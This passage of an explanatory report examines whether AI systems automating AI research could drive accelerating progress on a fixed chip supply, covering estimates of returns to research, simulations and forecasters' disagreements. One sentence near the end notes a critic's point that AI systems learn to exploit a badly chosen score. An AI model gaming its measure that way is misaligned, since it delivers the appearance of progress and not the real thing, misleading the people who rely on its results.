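In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. That conclusion is not certain, because METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If part of that earlier period was unusually slow, progress could be twice the average without being twice the fastest pace. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to compute, which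 is also relevant to the second condition.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts expected progress, so Anthropic could say this without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace.

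## Would progress keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing?

Anthropic's speed-up happened while its supply of chips was growing. If that growth stopped, AI systems could still improve their own methods, and better methods would let the same chips do more research. Whether progress then accelerated or faded would depend on how quickly further improvements got harder to find. Some published estimates imply acceleration and others imply fading, and many of them count gains that came partly from larger training runs. But if AI had already taken over the research, even fading progress could bring several fourfold gains in efficiency.

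### A feedback loop on fixed chips

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Progress would hold steady if each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last.

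The general model has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress, but with total research input R in place of compute for experiments:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI methods and k is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

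g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose that efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates. Then g has stayed constant, so growth in R^λ must have exactly offset growth in A^β. In other words, λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, which gives

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input) = λ/β

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises.

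Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1).

| r | Time to 4x | Time to 32x | Time to about 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 months | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.9 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 1.6 months | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

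The value of r hardly affects the first fourfold gain, but it matters enormously for a thousandfold one.

If r is below 1, progress would continue as long as the supply of chips kept growing steadily. Research input would grow through new chips as well as better methods, and the growth rate of efficiency would settle at r/(1 − r) times that of the chip supply, or 2.3 times for an r of 0.7. A freeze on chips would change the outcome most in this case, because with an r above 1, progress would accelerate with or without new chips.

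When r is above 1, the equation also implies that efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. If each generation took a fixed three months to train, progress could become very fast but never infinitely fast.

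### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research, by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast the number of researchers grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, compares its estimate with earlier ones.

| Evidence | Who made the estimate | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
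| Mainly the compute needed to run models at a fixed score | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields of computing | Forethought, March 2025 | none given | 1–4 |

Four of the six ranges extend well below 1. Forethought also lowered its March 2025 range to 0.5–2 to allow for hardware that stays constant.

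Uncertainty about past efficiency gains accounts for much of the spread. To estimate r, Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 (about 2.5x a year) by a staff growth rate of 0.86 (about 2.4x a year), both expressed as natural logarithms. With the same staff growth, an efficiency gain of 1.5x a year would give an r of 0.47, and a gain of 10x a year would give 2.7. Both gains are within the range of published estimates. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figure describes the hiring boom after ChatGPT, while some of the efficiency data go back to 2012.

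Estimates of r that count only researchers as an input also credit them with progress that came from extra chips. If labour and compute for experiments have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, and both grew at the same rate, labour accounts for half the progress. An apparent r of 1.4 would then fall to 0.7 once the supply of chips stopped growing.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, makes a smaller correction for this. It reaches its median of 1.2 through a series of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

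| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The doubling for capability, for example, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The reduction from 4 to 3 is half as large as the equal-weights calculation requires. Davidson and Houlden justify this partly by arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run hasn't grown, because the largest training runs grew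 too. An r of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence that r is above 1.

More efficient AI researchers might not be enough, because some research tasks may still need people. Tadepalli therefore adds a separate condition for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people will limit progress, while improving capability alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

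Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how fast capability grows. By this calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The capability condition, like r, has a threshold of 1. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. But the calculation assumes that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests, which are tidier than real work.

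Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model omits limits on compute for training and experiments. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

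### Gains that came from larger training runs

The efficiency figures used to estimate r may also be too high, because they include compute-dependent gains that grew along with training runs. That growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through a correction using invented numbers.

For example, a company might train its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and then use new methods to train its best 2026 model with 3×10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3x. To find out how much the new methods would help if its chip supply were fixed, the company would have to run them at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP.

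| | New methods at the 2026 scale | New methods at the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with the new methods | 3×10^25 FLOP | 1×10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the old methods would need | 1×10^26 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | about 3x | 2.5x |
| r, with Tadepalli's staff growth | 1.28 | 1.07 |

The correction lowers r by about a sixth, or by nearly a quarter if the first gain is left at 3.3x instead of rounded to 3x. In this example r stays just above 1, but the same correction would lower an initial estimate of 1.1 to below 1.

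Davidson thinks the bias is probably small at AI companies, guessing that they compare each new model with a fairly recent one. Training compute grows only a few-fold between the two. Both use the Transformer, so its growing advantage over older designs doesn't affect the comparison. Companies haven't published how they measure their progress, and Davidson wants them to release results for new methods at earlier scales.

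The correction could be much larger for estimates that compare methods over many years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in the size of training runs. With the actual growth, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. A slowdown of that size would nearly halve r, lowering even Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so r would be lower still without another discovery of that size.

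These results have led some people to doubt that a software-only explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the gains at the 2025 scale to the two big scale-dependent changes, and a reader concluded that such an explosion was unlikely or would be slow.

The two sides are largely correcting different numbers. Davidson's small correction applies to a company comparing its models from one year to the next, while the halving applies to comparisons with 2017 designs. The public estimates of r use data from many years, so they probably need more than the small correction. But the full halving may be too much, because the 21,400x gain depends on an uncertain extrapolation for LSTMs.

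Davidson's method may also underestimate how much a fixed chip supply would slow progress. Until now, training runs have kept growing, so researchers have regularly had a new scale at which nobody had looked for better methods. Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale still measures progress at a scale that was new a year earlier. After several years on the same chips, researchers would have found most of the easy improvements at that scale. Some good methods are also easier to notice in larger runs, where they have a greater advantage over a well-tuned baseline.

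One of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments allows for this effect and lowers r from 3 to 1.7. They based it on the two halving times for image recognition, 9 and 16 months, because the slower one tracks a fixed level of accuracy. The two studies also used different data and statistical methods, so the gap between the halving times is only a rough measure of the effect of scale.

Scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that if each scale has its own set of useful methods, we can infer little from past progress about how many remain to be found at scales nobody has reached. If an explosion began after training runs had grown to 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods left to find that don't work at today's scale, but there is no evidence about how many.

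### Simulating an explosion

Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate what would happen after AI took over all AI research while compute stayed constant. They varied the inputs over wide ranges and counted how often the simulations reached a given amount of progress.

| Progress, at the recent pace | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
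| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

They assume that effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year, with better software contributing half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Three years of progress at that rate is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or about five successive fourfold gains, all from software. Ten years of progress would be almost 17 fourfold gains.

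The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that software progress then immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply about 10x. A Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 15x. A factor of 2.8 comes from having more researchers, and a factor of 5.5 comes from faster thinking, which doesn't duplicate work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

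Even 8x could be too high, because the elasticity suggested by manufacturing data would limit the speed-up to less than 6x. The simulation assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out such a limit.

The initial speed-up matters at least as much as r for moderate amounts of progress. If software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, a company can make several years' worth of progress before the speed-up fades much. Making ten years' worth in a single year usually requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time.

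Davidson and Houlden got similar results when they allowed for the time needed to retrain models, or for AI taking over research gradually. But they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say its exact numbers should not be trusted. The model also assumes that nobody slows the process down, for example to check whether the new systems are safe.

### How far efficiency could rise

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how little computation a given ability requires. The simulation lowers r with each doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI systems that can do all the research. If the true figure is 6, ten years' worth of progress on the same chips is impossible however fast the research goes, because it would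 take 10 orders of magnitude.

They reached this range in two steps. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, and guess that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold.

Forethought then estimates that the best possible learning method could be another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude better than human learning. People spend much of their lives learning things that have nothing to do with AI research, and even their study materials are far from ideal. The brain also has physical constraints that software doesn't, such as slow signals between distant regions.

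The largest factor, 10x to 100,000x, comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Under this rule, a model should get about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it receives one per second. By that rule, a much smaller brain with far more experience would use the same computation better.

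James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate. It implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The Chinchilla rule comes from experiments with Transformers that learn from text, and it may not apply to brains at all. Leaving this factor out lowers the total range by one to five orders of magnitude, before the trimming that Davidson and Houlden applied to the top end. That would usually still leave room for a thousandfold gain, but less often for ten years of progress.

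The simulation's most extreme outcomes have little historical precedent, though a single fourfold gain is well within past experience. Forethought notes that the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2 improved about 100-fold in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

### What divides the forecasters

Predictions from November 2026 differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenarios, discusses the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Cotra had extrapolated from METR's findings at Anthropic earlier that month, and Dwarkesh Patel explained why he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

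| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | AI's help with research keeps compounding |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Progress accelerates a lot once AI does all the research |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research is mostly work with checkable results |
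| Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same explosion before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation | The evidence for a long feedback loop on fixed chips is weak |

Cotra starts from the estimate that Anthropic's researchers already work about ten times as fast with AI. If better AI increases this uplift faster than ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating. This is the same condition as an r above 1, except that Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing and people still direct much of the research. The argument also assumes that AI caused the recent speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was late to adopt a training method that OpenAI already used, the speed-up was a one-time jump that won't compound.

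Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. Mowshowitz reckons that METR's finding of a doubled pace puts progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote.

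Other evidence suggests that the same scenario is too fast. Naam calculates that the task lengths it implied, at an 80% success rate, are more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. Both comparisons could be correct, because a company's models can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while failing at long, messy ones. Which comparison matters more depends on how much of AI research is messy.

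Patel thinks most of it does not. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. METR's findings helped persuade him, as did how quickly AI went from failing at school mathematics to solving famous open problems.

Patel accepts that AI is still poor at inventing new theories, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly wants a method that works, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. Trying huge numbers of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable. He cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

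One critic objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining what to measure, since AI systems learn to exploit a badly chosen score. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that several good measures already exist, including loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that researchers without expertise in other fields made most of the improvements in public training data, by filtering text and generating more of it.

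These are good reasons to expect AI to take over much of the experimental work. They are weaker evidence that progress would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips, because testing a training method, unlike checking a proof, requires a training run. Patel expects about six years' worth of progress in one year, as much as between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the chance of that is between 20% and 60%, even after AI has taken over all the research.

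Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about this feedback loop. Erdil doubts that better AI on a fixed pool of chips and data could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude. The computer chess estimate that Erdil helped produce has a central value below 1, which fits this view, although chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. During the conversation, Erdil put the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%. According to Patel, the two agreed on more than expected, including that society needs a plan for an explosion even at those odds.

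Someone can doubt that an explosion would last long and still expect a short one. Forethought cites a 2025 work in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett were sceptical that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. A tenfold gain would be far less than the three years of progress in the simulations, but more than enough for a single fourfold gain in efficiency.
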